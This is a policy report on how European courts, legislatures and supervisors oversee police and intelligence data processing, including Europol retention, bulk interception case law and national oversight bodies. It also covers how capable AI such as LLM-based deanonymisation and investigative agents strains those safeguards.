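- An agency could refuse an access request as manifestly unfounded if the person made it for a purpose other than protecting her data. A woman who wants to know what Europol holds in order to prepare a lawsuit might receive a refusal for that reason.
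- The rule on decisions made solely by automated means would specify when such decisions are allowed. The current article prohibits those with serious consequences unless EU law authorises them with safeguards.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for this proposal. It calls the changes limited and largely technical and expects them to have minimal effect on fundamental rights. That description fits the transfer of existing powers into one text but not the three changes above. The Commission consulted the four agencies concerned and the EDPS, but not the people whose access requests the change would affect.

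Neither proposal would help the EDPS defend an order against new legislation. A regulation could not give it the right to sue the legislature, because the treaty determines who has that right.

The EDPS responded to the European Commission's second proposal in Opinion 17/2026, which the Council sent to national delegations on 20 August 2026. EDRi and Statewatch reject the direction of the Europol proposal, while the EDPS objects mainly to its safeguards. The EDPS's position is easier to act on because legislators can accept the Commission's case for better analysis and still require an end date for unsorted data.

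Both proposals are now before Parliament and the Council, which must agree on the same text. The 2022 negotiations are a reason to follow the last stage closely and to read the transitional provisions first.

### Democratic correction or legalisation after the fact

The events of 2022 can be read in two ways. In one reading, a supervisor filled a gap in the law with a deadline that police found unworkable, and elected legislators then set a different one. In the other, an agency broke the law for years and, once caught, had the law changed to legalize what it had done.

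Each reading fits a different part of the amendment. The new deadlines for data that Europol would receive in future were a correction of the first kind, even if they are generous, because setting their length is a legislature's job.

Articles 74a and 74b fit the second reading better. They applied to data that Europol already held, after a final decision had required Europol to sort or erase it, and the Council document links them to that decision. The legislature limited Europol's powers with conditions such as confirmation from the sending state and the EDPS's approval for longer sorting periods. But a state's confirmation protects the investigation more than it protects bystanders whose data Europol holds.

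More evidence would show how far each reading holds:

| Evidence | Supports correction if | Supports legalisation if | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Europol needed to sort each dataset | Many datasets took longer than six months despite adequate staff | Most took less, or waited because nobody worked on them | None took more than 18 months in the first three years under the new rules |
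| Old data kept only because of the new articles | Europol kept a few datasets for named investigations | Europol kept most of the stock | Europol deleted some contributions; no published total |
| Results from the data it kept | The data helped solve serious cases that other sources could not | Europol rarely used them | No published figures |
| Alternatives the legislature considered | It examined narrower options and explained why they would fail | It considered only how to keep the data | The Council document mentions operational consequences and the stakes of the order |

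Europol could supply most of the missing figures without revealing anything about a case, and Parliament can ask for them before it votes on the new regulation.

The same dispute could soon arise again. The EDPS is still investigating the Pressure Cooker and the Quick Response Area, and it may reach a decision while the new regulation is under negotiation. Legislators could prevent this by applying new data retention rules only to data received after the rules take effect, and keeping existing orders binding for older data. A later legislature could repeal such a clause, but it would have to do so openly and defend the change in a vote.

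## Overseeing intelligence services

The EDPS can order Europol to erase data, but many data protection supervisors have no such power over intelligence services, because EU data protection law and the AI Act exclude national security. Courts, special commissions and tribunals do most of this oversight, and the European Court of Human Rights sets their common minimum standard.

### What the Convention requires of bulk interception

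In bulk interception, an intelligence service copies the traffic on selected cables or radio links and searches the copies. At least seven European states officially did this in 2021, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. The court decided that case on 25 May 2021, the same day as *Big Brother Watch v. UK*.

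In the British case, the European Court of Human Rights held that states may intercept in bulk to protect national security against serious external threats. It divided the process into four stages. Suppose a hotel owner in Malmö emails a guest in Ankara:

1. The service copies the email along with everything else on the cable, and may discard it almost at once.
2. Software checks the copy against selectors, which are search terms such as an email address, or against a more complex query.
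3. If the email matches, an analyst may read it.
4. The service keeps the email, uses it in a report or passes it to a foreign partner.

The right to private life applies at every stage. The intrusion is slight if the service discards the email immediately, and greatest when an analyst studies its content or its sender. The court rejected the British government's argument that the only meaningful intrusion came when someone selected a message for examination. It noted that storing personal data is an intrusion even if only a computer can interpret them. A service therefore cannot avoid the safeguards by having software read the messages instead of people.

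In an ordinary criminal case, police need a reasonable suspicion before they tap a phone. That test does not suit a method meant to find unknown threats, so the court required "end-to-end safeguards" instead. The service must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive must approve the operation at the outset, an independent authority must supervise it, and a further review must be available afterwards.

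The approving body need not be a court, but it must know the purpose of the operation, the cables involved and at least the types of selector. The British and Dutch governments had objected that explaining the selectors in a warrant would seriously weaken the method, and the court accepted that listing all of them may be impossible. But for each selector linked to an identifiable person, the court requires the service to record why it needs the selector, and someone inside the service must verify those reasons before the selector is used.

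The court then tested both countries against eight criteria. The British judgment concerned a law of 2000, which Parliament had already replaced.

| What national law must define | UK, under the 2000 Act | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for interception | Broad but acceptable | Passed |
| When a service may intercept a person's communications | Passed | Passed |
| Authorisation | Failed: a minister approved warrants, applications did not name types of selector, and selectors linked to a person needed no prior internal approval | Passed: a special court approves missions in the presence of a privacy representative |
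| Selecting, examining and using the material | Failed: the law left it too unclear what analysts could examine | Passed |
| Passing material to others | Passed | Failed: no duty to consider people's privacy before sending material abroad |
| Duration, storage and erasure | Passed | Failed in part: no clear rule on destroying material without personal data |
| Independent supervision | Passed | Passed |
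| Independent review afterwards | Passed | Failed: the supervisor also handled complaints and gave complainants no reasons |

Sweden's main failings came at the end of the process, unlike the UK's, which came at the start. Sweden's inspectorate could order the signals intelligence agency to stop collecting data or to destroy it, and it carried out 102 inspections in eight years. But when someone complained, the inspectorate might have to judge operations it had supervised itself, and it told the complainant only that it had investigated. The European Court of Human Rights pointed to the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal as proof that a state can handle complaints better without endangering security. Anyone who suspects they are under surveillance can complain to this tribunal, which publishes its legal rulings.

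The British law also violated freedom of expression, because no judge or other independent body had to approve searches aimed at journalists.

Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) sides with critics who call the two judgments a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". Three judges who voted with the majority also wanted stricter minimum safeguards. However, the court had already accepted bulk interception in principle in two older cases, and in 2021 it lengthened the list of conditions.

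The rule on selectors has a more practical weakness. The strictest check applies when an analyst enters a known person's address. A query for everyone who bought a new SIM card near a border and then switched off their old phone produces a list of people, but it escapes that check because it names nobody. The approving body may see only a general description of such queries. Supervisors should therefore treat a query that singles people out by their behaviour as seriously as a selector that names someone.

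### Data that companies must hand over

EU law becomes relevant when a state requires companies to do part of its intelligence services' work. On 6 October 2020 the EU Court of Justice decided two sets of cases on this point.

*Privacy International* concerned British agencies that had obtained communications data in bulk from telephone and internet companies. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court held that a state may not require companies to pass everyone's traffic and location data to intelligence agencies, even for national security.

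In *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian laws, the court allowed states to make companies *keep* such data on everyone, but only while the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review it.

The same threat can justify automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data, but the criteria and the human check on each hit must meet conditions like those the court later set for screening air passengers. Collecting an individual's data in real time requires a valid reason to suspect involvement in terrorism and prior approval by a court or an independent body whose decision is binding.

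These rulings do not apply to a service that taps a cable with its own equipment and requires nothing of any company. Two services can therefore hold the same data under different rules, depending on whether a company or the service itself copied it. An overseer should find out how a service obtained the data before deciding which safeguards apply.

### The German ruling on foreigners abroad

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, long relied on a general description of its tasks as its legal basis for intercepting communications between foreigners abroad. Specific rules followed only in 2016 (Bundesregierung, 2020). The Federal Constitutional Court found those rules unconstitutional on 19 May 2020, because German authorities must respect the secrecy of telecommunications wherever they act and whatever the nationality of those affected.

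The court still allowed the BND to intercept without suspicion for foreign intelligence. The law must limit how much traffic the service monitors, filter out purely domestic communications and protect confidential relationships, such as those between journalists and their sources. It must also provide comprehensive independent control, which the federal data protection commissioner had long demanded, as BfDI (2020) noted. (BfDI is the German abbreviation for the commissioner.)

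Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council. One part of the council works like a court and reviews the legality of surveillance orders, many of them in advance. The other carries out administrative checks.

A legislature can easily satisfy such a judgment on paper with a volume limit that may do little to restrict monitoring. In July 2026 Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior ministry official, analysed a draft reform of the intelligence laws at the request of GFF. The draft would halve the BND's monitoring limit from 30 to 15 percent. But Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, points out that the percentage refers to the networks' capacity, not to the traffic flowing through them. Even Germany's largest internet exchange usually runs at no more than 15 percent of capacity. If a cable can carry 100 units of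 data but carries only 15, a 15 percent limit lets the service copy everything.

### The Netherlands: an order to delete five datasets

In the Netherlands, the Investigatory Powers Commission can veto surveillance in advance, and a separate review committee, the CTIVD, later examines what the services did.

The Dutch intelligence services sometimes hack a computer system and copy a dataset covering millions of people, most of whom will never interest them. Under a 2017 act, they had one year, extendable once by six months, to assess whether such data were relevant, and then had to delete the rest. They got around the deadline by declaring entire datasets relevant.

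In 2020 the CTIVD found this practice unlawful, but its supervisory reports were not binding, and the ministers looked for ways to keep the data. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom then filed a complaint with the CTIVD's complaints department, which could issue binding decisions. In June 2022 the department ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets.

The services had received the same legal criticism two years earlier, but this time it came from a body that could bind them. The outcome also depended on a complaint from an organisation that knew enough to make one, largely because the CTIVD had published its findings. A non-binding report, if published, can give an outsider the basis for a binding case.

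A temporary Dutch act, in force since July 2024, lets ministers extend the retention of bulk datasets a year at a time. It also gives the CTIVD, the intelligence oversight committee, binding powers over some operations and allows appeals to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the technical expert on the Investigatory Powers Commission, resigned while the bill was being prepared because it would move some checks from before an operation to during or after it. The government argued that hackers working for foreign states change servers too quickly for the services to seek new approval each time. That is a good reason to approve an operation in broader terms, provided that the CTIVD follows it closely and can stop it.

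### The UK: two signatures and a lighter regime

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the UK now requires both a minister and a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) to approve a bulk warrant. This "double lock" fills the largest gap that the Strasbourg court found in the older law.

A judge who approves a warrant depends on the service's own account of its conduct. MI5, the domestic security service, had assured ministers and commissioners that it followed the rules for storing and deleting intercepted data. In 2019 it emerged that parts of its computer environment had lacked adequate controls for years and that people inside MI5 had known of the risk. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. Commissioners had approved warrants during that period relying on inaccurate assurances. A commissioner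 can reduce this risk by requiring a recent technical inspection of the system that will hold the data before approving or renewing a warrant.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 relaxed the rules for bulk personal datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Bulk personal datasets are collections of data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. To decide whether a dataset qualifies for the lighter rules, a service considers, for example, whether the people concerned made the data public themselves, whether the data are widely known and whether others already use them.

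Under this regime, the head of the service, or someone acting for them, authorises a category of datasets for up to 12 months, and a judicial commissioner must approve the category. The service can then add datasets that fit it without going back to the commissioner each time. The government argued that requiring a full warrant even for material anyone could download had made it hard for analysts to train machine-learning tools.

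The argument is convincing for a company register or a collection of news articles, but weaker for social media. Each post may be public, but ten years of one person's posts can reveal their health, friends and political views, especially if the service links them to other records. The act deals mainly with the dataset by itself, while much of the intrusion comes from combining it with other records. A commissioner could address this by approving a category only for stated uses, for instance allowing the service to train a translation model but not to search for individuals.

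### France: an algorithm that must report its hits

Since 2015, French law has allowed the intelligence services to run algorithms over communications data held by telecom companies to detect signs of terrorist threats. The legislature extended this power to foreign interference in 2024, on a trial basis. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an opinion from a dedicated commission, the CNCTR. The first algorithm began running in late 2017, more than two years after the law passed.

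The algorithm is not allowed to identify anyone. If it flags a phone or internet connection, the service needs another authorisation to find out whose it is, again after the CNCTR has given its opinion. This separates searching from identifying people, much as a German police law could allow a search for vehicles but not for their owners.

The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must report how many connections the algorithm flagged and assess how relevant they were. If an algorithm flagged 500 connections and only five deserved further investigation, the CNCTR would see that 99 percent of the hits were useless and could oppose renewal. Few European laws require services to report such a figure, and overseers elsewhere could copy the requirement for any tool that generates leads.

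Until 2021 the French prime minister could ignore the opinion of the oversight commission, the CNCTR. After *La Quadrature du Net*, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held that a non-binding opinion was not enough, and the legislature changed the procedure. If the prime minister now overrules a negative opinion, the Council of State must decide within 24 hours, and surveillance normally cannot start before it does. The CNCTR still cannot examine information that French services receive from foreign partners, so it sees only part of what analysts may combine with the algorithm's results.

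### Germany's supervisor cannot sue for access

The BND may secretly break into computers that foreigners use abroad if its president orders the operation. Until 2023 it stored the resulting data in a file known publicly only as "S." In December 2023 and January 2024 the federal data protection commissioner, then Ulrich Kelber, asked to see the president's orders for these operations. The BND refused, arguing among other things that only the Independent Control Council could review them.

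Kelber filed an objection with the Federal Chancellery, which is responsible for the BND. The Chancellery rejected it 20 days later, and he then sued. In a statement on the lawsuit, BfDI (2024) called the documents absolutely necessary for its checks.

The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case as inadmissible on 4 March 2026. The judgment, published as the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Klage der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit gegen den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2026), held that the commissioner could not go to court to enforce a right to see the orders. It left open whether she had such a right. When the commissioner finds a breach at the BND, the law lets her object to the Chancellery and ask for a response, but not give the BND instructions. The judges concluded that a right to sue for access would get around this limit.

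Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Kelber's successor, argued that without a way to enforce access, the services and their ministries would decide what a supervisor could inspect. She also pointed out that she and the BND had no common superior who could settle the dispute. The court considered this irrelevant to whether she could sue. It noted that the legislature had given her stronger powers over the Federal Criminal Police Office and could have given her the same powers over the BND.

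As in the EDPS's defeat in Luxembourg, the supervisor had a task but no standing to defend it. Private claimants can succeed, as in an earlier case in which the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2017) ordered the BND to stop storing and using a claimant's telephone metadata in a database called VERAS. But a claimant has to know enough about a secret database to sue over it, and the commissioner's inspections are one of the few ways such knowledge could become public.

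The draft reform of July 2026 would end the dispute by removing the commissioner from oversight of the BND altogether. With a single overseer, the BND could no longer refuse one body by referring to another. But Schantz regrets the change, mainly because the control council lacks the commissioner's technical expertise. He also criticises the draft for letting the council review only the processing of personal data, rather than the legality of everything the BND does.

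### Analysis without specific rules

German law regulates how the services intercept messages in much more detail than how they analyse them. In *Algorithmische Aufklärung*, a study for the Berlin think tank interface, Ruckerbauer and Goll (2024) traced the services' efforts to automate analysis back to at least 2014. That year the domestic service began setting up units to analyse complex data, and the BND was developing better ways to merge and search data in a project called AIDA. They found no statute that specifically authorised such complex analysis within a service or set conditions for it.

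The services rely instead on general clauses that let them process data needed for their tasks. For the BND, this includes data on events abroad that matter for foreign and security policy. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts such broad clauses only for minor intrusions. Ruckerbauer and Goll argue that the clauses cannot authorise software that builds movement profiles or predicts behaviour.

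To set up a searchable file, the service writes down the file's purpose, who may use it and how long it will keep the data, and the responsible ministry must approve. The data protection commissioner must have a chance to comment, but the service can go ahead even if she considers the file unconstitutional.

The 2023 judgment on police analysis does not apply directly to the intelligence services. The services cannot arrest anyone, so the constitution allows them to act at an earlier stage. Ruckerbauer and Goll accept this, but point out that the services often pass their findings to authorities that can make arrests. Ruckerbauer and Goll want the legislature to set thresholds, exclude data from bugged homes, require written reasons for the most intrusive analyses and give the commissioner binding powers.

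The study had to rely on leaked documents, parliamentary answers and the BND's own website for its account of current practice, so it cannot show how intrusive the tools are in daily use. Its legal argument does not depend on that evidence: if the severity of an intrusion depends on what the law allows, as the court held for the police, a general clause with no limits on data or methods is a problem however carefully analysts behave.

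The 2026 draft would at last regulate the BND's use of AI. It separates running an analysis from retrieving its results, which Schantz welcomes because the law can then set different conditions for each. But he finds the rules surprisingly simple given that they permit self-learning systems, personality profiles and automated threat assessments. The draft does not specify which data may go into an analysis or whether the BND may merge them permanently. Some analyses would require only the lowest of the draft's threat levels.

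The government argues that analysis should not face a higher threshold than collection, because otherwise the power to collect would be pointless. The Federal Constitutional Court took a different view of police analysis in 2023, because combining data can reveal more than collecting them did. Even with a higher threshold for combining two phone lists, analysts could still use each list for the purpose that justified collecting it.

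### Who inspects the software

Most intelligence inspections grew out of checking warrants. The UK's former interception commissioner is a well-documented example. In 2016 the commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61 percent of those in force at the end of the year. Inspectors chose warrants covering different threats, read the files in advance, then questioned analysts and technical staff. They also read analysts' statements explaining why they needed a selector.

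Inspectors can review a much larger share of warrants than of individual searches, but one bulk warrant can cover a great many searches. The UK government told the European Court of Human Rights that its agencies might run many thousands of queries a week on the communications data of people in the UK alone. An inspector can therefore find every warrant satisfactory and still know little about how often a tool points to the wrong person.

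Several countries have added technical expertise to oversight, which used to be lawyers' work. The UK's current commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel. The Dutch CTIVD has technical staff and direct access to the services' systems, and in 2022 it published a review of tools that automatically search open sources. French law requires one of the CNCTR's nine members to be an expert in electronic communications. The court-like part of Germany's control council consists of experienced federal judges and prosecutors, and Schantz wants the council to recruit more people from outside the judiciary and administration.

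One expert on a commission can explain a system to the other members but cannot test dozens of tools. Published reviews deal mainly with whether a service had authority to use a tool and how long it kept the data, and seldom report measured error rates. To measure error rates, inspectors need their own test data. They could run 1,000 recordings with known content through a speech recognition program, including dialects the service often hears, and count the mistakes. This requires staff with security clearances and time on the service's computers, but the inspectors do not need to know the identity of any real target.

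The German draft provides for spot checks of AI tools and requires people with legal training to assess them before use. Schantz objects that testing before use also needs technical experts, and the draft gives the control council no special role in it. Without outside testing, the BND would largely assess its own software. Under the draft, the council would review biometric matching against the internet every two years. Schantz considers this too infrequent for a new and fast-changing method, especially as the BND would not have to document each use.

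### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Intelligence services have good reasons to hide some of what their software does. As with the Dutch fraud model SyRI, people who know what triggers an alert can avoid it. In 2024 the German government refused to tell parliament how the intelligence services use AI, citing this risk and the risk that an adversary could mislead a service's AI by tampering with commercial data before the service buys them. Courts often accept such arguments. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024) rejected a journalist's claim for answers about the BND's use of the spyware Pegasus, after the government had invoked the need to protect its sources, methods and cooperation with foreign services.

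These reasons apply more strongly to some facts than to others. A list of suppliers, datasets and alert criteria would help an adversary, but saying in general terms that a service uses machine learning to find people who behave like known smugglers would help very little. The BND has published roughly that on its website, in portraits of its employees. Ruckerbauer and Goll note that other countries' services disclose far more about their technology. The German government could therefore tell parliament what kinds of analysis the services perform, and under what rules, without naming products.

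Keeping information from the public does not justify keeping it from an overseer with security clearance. Services sometimes invoke the "third-party rule", under which they may not pass on a foreign partner's information without its consent. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required the legislature to ensure that this rule does not block independent oversight. A service can agree with its partners in advance that the oversight body counts as part of the recipient, so that inspectors can trace the data without asking for permission each time.

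Even a well-informed overseer is less effective if nobody outside can see its reasoning. In the Swedish case, the European Court of Human Rights found that a complaints system without reasoned decisions was "too dependent on the initiative and perseverance of appointed officials". An overseer could at least give its reasons to a lawyer with security clearance who represents the complainant's interests. If it also publishes its legal rulings with operational details removed, other services can learn where the limits lie. The CTIVD reported that the Dutch services had unlawfully kept bulk datasets, and Bits of Freedom was able to bring its complaint even though the CTIVD had not published whose systems the services had hacked.

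## What capable AI does to each safeguard

Courts and legislatures designed most of these safeguards for software that searches labelled fields such as names and numbers. Capable AI, meaning current language models and AI agents, can also read, link and interpret unsorted messages, images and records with little human work. Some safeguards still work when agencies use capable AI, but others depended on software lacking these abilities.

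### What researchers have measured

People who write online under a pseudonym used to be fairly safe, because unmasking someone could take a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this work. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, account handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

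In a second test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised what each person had revealed, and the software turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. One model picked the most likely match from the 100 accounts with the most similar embeddings, and a stronger model checked the choice. When the researchers set the system so that 99 percent of its matches were right, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older statistical method, which compares attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent.

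These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. The people in the test had linked their pseudonymous accounts to a CV, so they were not hiding, and every profile had a match to find. The method did much worse at linking the same person's comments in different film forums on Reddit, finding 2.8 percent of users at the same precision. It did much better when people had written more. At 90 percent precision, it found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. But newer models have since overtaken the ones in these tests.

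Profiling someone is easier when the agent starts with a real name. Given little more than a name and an employer or university, the agent in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled a profile from public sources within 10 minutes, for under $3. More than 90 percent of its statements were correct, including some facts it had to infer by combining sources. For example, a student might post a conference acceptance email with her name blacked out and later praise the food near her campus. An agent can get her city from the second post and check it against the conference's public list of papers to identify her. But at 90 percent accuracy, a profile of 50 statements would contain about five false ones, and the text doesn't mark which they are.

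Models can also infer traits that a text never states. Chen and colleagues give the example of a driver who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that suggests the driver is in Melbourne. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models which handle images are good at working out where someone took a photograph and seldom refuse to do so. Only 5.8 percent of the published work reviewed in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) concerns such inferences.

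All these tests used public or volunteered material. Police files usually already contain names, numbers and locations, which make linking easier, so the percentages do not apply to a police platform. The studies do show that a model can link people through ordinary prose, and how much this costs.

### What police and intelligence services use

The most reliable account of AI in an intelligence service comes from New Zealand, where the inspector-general examined both agencies from the inside. Horsley (2026) confirms in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* that they use AI for tasks such as triaging large, complex or unstructured data before people analyse it. He found that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them.

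The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI systems. One entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, describes a language model that the immigration enforcement agency ICE uses to summarise and sort tips from the public. Another describes a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants. DHS says that officers check the tool's results before acting. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law enforcement uses that the department rates "high impact". The article also lists DHS software for triaging smartphone data and analysing social media.

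In Europe, the public record mostly covers plans and legal powers. British police are developing tools with Palantir to analyse data from seized phones with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). In Germany, the Bundestag has passed the intelligence law reform that Schantz criticised in draft. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, argue that a sense of urgency served as a "magic formula" for setting aside established legal requirements. They also find it hard to understand why the reform sets different controls for the foreign service (BND) and the domestic service (BfV), since they think the BfV should face the stricter ones.

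Claims about British intelligence agencies are less certain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the agencies can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. The campaign group acknowledges that it inferred this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements.

The confirmed uses of AI by European agencies are summarising, sorting and extracting information, and these are enough to strain several safeguards. No European agency has confirmed that it lets AI agents monitor a whole population's data and choose targets on their own. Secrecy makes this weak reassurance, but an overseer who assumes that agencies do this will look for the wrong system.

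### The cost of reading a million messages

Suppose police seize phones containing a million messages and want to find every mention of a weapons delivery. An officer who needs ten seconds per message would take about 2,800 hours to read them all, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. At €40 an hour, that would cost about €111,000.

Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a word or part of a word. Suppose each message takes 50 tokens, including its sender and time, and the model writes a 20-token label for each. List prices differ widely between models, so take round figures of €5 per million tokens read and €25 per million written. If the model marks 1 percent of the messages as relevant and an officer spends a minute on each of those, the comparison looks like this:

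| Step | Officer time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officers read everything | 2,778 hours | €111,000 |
| A model reads and labels everything | None | €750 |
| Officers check the 10,000 messages it marks | 167 hours | €6,700 |

Even at ten times the assumed price, the model would cost about 7 percent as much as the officers. Human checking accounts for almost all the remaining expense, which gives a force a financial reason to check less.

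Until now, the labour of reading has limited surveillance even where the law did not. A force with ten analysts could read the phones of only a few suspects, so it had to choose the most important ones. Police could lawfully hold a witness's messages for years and never open them. Rohrbach writes in her article's subtitle that data analysis needs human rights limits because human limits are becoming obsolete. In the US, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans when agencies collect foreign intelligence without a warrant.

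Governments present the same change as a benefit, which it is for victims waiting for an investigation. Britain's planned police AI hub could free up 3,000 officers, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) that the cybersecurity chief of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, expects tasks that now take analysts days or weeks to be finished "much faster".

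Police still have to obtain the data, and officers still have to go in person to question or arrest someone. But the number of people whose private messages a force can examine no longer depends much on how many staff it has.

### Thresholds when the search never ends

A threshold such as an identifiable danger depends on an officer deciding to run a search, so that an inspector can later ask what she knew when she ran it. An AI agent can instead work on a standing instruction. After the filling station robbery near Kassel, a detective might tell an agent to check every new police record for dark estate cars and report anything suspicious. The facts may justify this on the first day, but three months later the agent would still be checking new records, although the robbers may be in custody.

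Repeating a search also produces more false alarms. Suppose an agent assesses 200,000 people and wrongly flags one in 10,000. One search produces 20 false alarms, and searching daily at the same error rate produces 7,300 a year, although many may concern the same people.

A single request can also grow. If the detective names one man, the agent may look up his contacts, then their cars, and then the car owners' old cases. The detective has facts about the man, but none about the people the agent reaches at the third step.

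A legislature can deal with both problems by treating a standing instruction as a surveillance measure in its own right. The instruction would expire after a fixed period unless officers justified it with current facts, much as the authorisation for France's intelligence algorithms needs renewal after two months. The agent would also need approval before extending a search to a new person.

Horsley explains that in New Zealand a warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI as such. This is sensible because it stops an agency from claiming that new software needs no warrant. But unless the judge writes a limit into it, the same warrant could cover an officer reading one conversation or a model analysing all of them.

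The FBI already uses three commercial tools to monitor public sources continuously. Biometric Update's *How commercial surveillance tools became essential to FBI investigations* describes the result as a "continuous, data-driven capability". But the US privacy board that disclosed the tools also reported that the bureau does not buy continuous or real-time location data from phone or internet companies, according to MLex's *US privacy board details AI tools used by FBI in counterterrorism efforts* (2025).

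### Purpose limits and facts nobody collected

Purpose limitation works best when each piece of information is labelled with its source, but a fact that a model infers has no such label. Suppose the witness in Marburg told detectives that she saw the burglar while coming home from dialysis, "as I do every Tuesday and Friday". A model asked to list people who are regularly away from home could include her name, illness and weekly timetable. Police never set out to collect information about her health, so no field marks it as sensitive.

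An overseer can ask what power police would have needed to obtain the inferred fact directly, as with data that police buy. In this case it might be a power to demand medical records, and the conditions for that power should also apply to the inference. The software must mark the fact as inferred, as the EDPS asked Europol to do with its models' output, and link it to the sentence it was inferred from. Otherwise, nobody will know to ask what power was needed.

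The AI Act closes only part of the gap. It bans inferring religion or political opinions from biometric data, but the ban does not cover a model that infers them from text messages.

Removing names no longer does much to prevent identification either. The French separation between flagging a connection and identifying its user was always partly a legal fiction. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that four points in time and space are enough to single out 95 percent of people in mobile phone data. Language models make it possible to single people out from prose as well. A rule against identifying people therefore needs controls on what the software may search for.

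Excluding whole datasets still works if the exclusion covers every route to the data, because a model cannot analyse data it has no access to. In a 2022 review of tools that automatically search open sources, the Dutch CTIVD found that such tools could search hundreds of sources at once, including leaked datasets and location data. It considered this a more serious intrusion than lawmakers had foreseen when they drafted the 2017 act.

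A government can also remove the barriers between datasets. The US Department of Homeland Security has paid Palantir to build "dashboards" on individuals from information that agencies had previously kept separate, including data from Medicaid (the public health insurance programme) and the tax authority, according to a brief from the University of Michigan (2026). This required no advanced inference, and technical safeguards would not have prevented it.

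Suppliers offer software meant to respect legal limits by itself. In Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026), the phone forensics company Cellebrite says its agent Genesis answers investigators' questions while staying within the scope of a warrant. An overseer can test this claim by loading a phone with invented messages, some outside the warrant, and checking which ones the agent opens.

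### Erasing what a model has read

An order to erase a phone's contents assumes that the contents are in files someone can delete. Once a language model has worked on them, traces may exist in several other places:

- **Summaries and profiles.** Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search services still showed a person's profile, including a phone number, after she had deleted the original posts.
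- **Embeddings.** The search index holds a list of numbers for each message, and researchers have inferred sensitive traits from such lists.
- **An agent's memory.** *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes attacks that recovered private information from agents' stored notes, and research on how skills learned from earlier tasks retain sensitive details.
- **Trained weights.** Researchers have extracted passages of training data word for word, including personal information, and larger models are more vulnerable, according to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025).

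The first three are manageable if the software attaches the source record's number to everything it derives from that record. Deleting the record can then delete the rest automatically. Removing a record's influence from a model's weights is much harder, because training spreads the influence of each text across the whole model. The safest rule is to train no model on data that the agency may later have to erase. Police can follow this rule and still use language models. DHS states that the model that extracts addresses for ICE is commercial and was not trained on ICE data.

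A supervisor can test an erasure by adding a fictitious person to the data beforehand. If the system can still answer questions about him after the deadline, some of his data survived. A failure to answer is encouraging but does not prove that every trace is gone.

AI also weakens Europol's argument for keeping unsorted data so long, which rested on the time that sorting takes. If a model proposed a category for each of the 300 contacts on a phone and showed the messages that supported it, and an analyst needed a minute to confirm or reject each proposal, one phone would take five hours. Five analysts could sort 300 phones in about eight weeks, well within the six-month limit that the EDPS ordered and Europol rejected. Difficult cases would take longer, but even if the total time tripled, the work would fit into six months.

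Agencies can use the same technology to argue the opposite, that data should be kept longer. If next year's model may find a link that this year's missed, old data become more valuable and erasing them becomes a greater loss. This is a stronger form of Europol's argument about the network's accountant. Because there will always be a better model, the argument would always justify keeping the data, and a legislature that accepts it for bystanders' data has in effect abandoned retention limits.

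### Logs of an agent's work

When an officer asks an AI agent to investigate a name, the agent may run 300 searches before it replies. If Hesse's 14,000 cases a year each involved one such request, the log would gain 4.2 million entries a year. An inspector who samples individual entries would see only disconnected parts of investigations, so she should instead sample the officers' requests and follow each one through all its searches.

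A log of an AI agent's searches can be more complete than a record of a detective's work, because the agent reaches data only through the platform, which can record every step, while a detective may remember a name from another case. The log also has to record which officer started the agent. Otherwise, thousands of searches will appear under a system account for which nobody is accountable.

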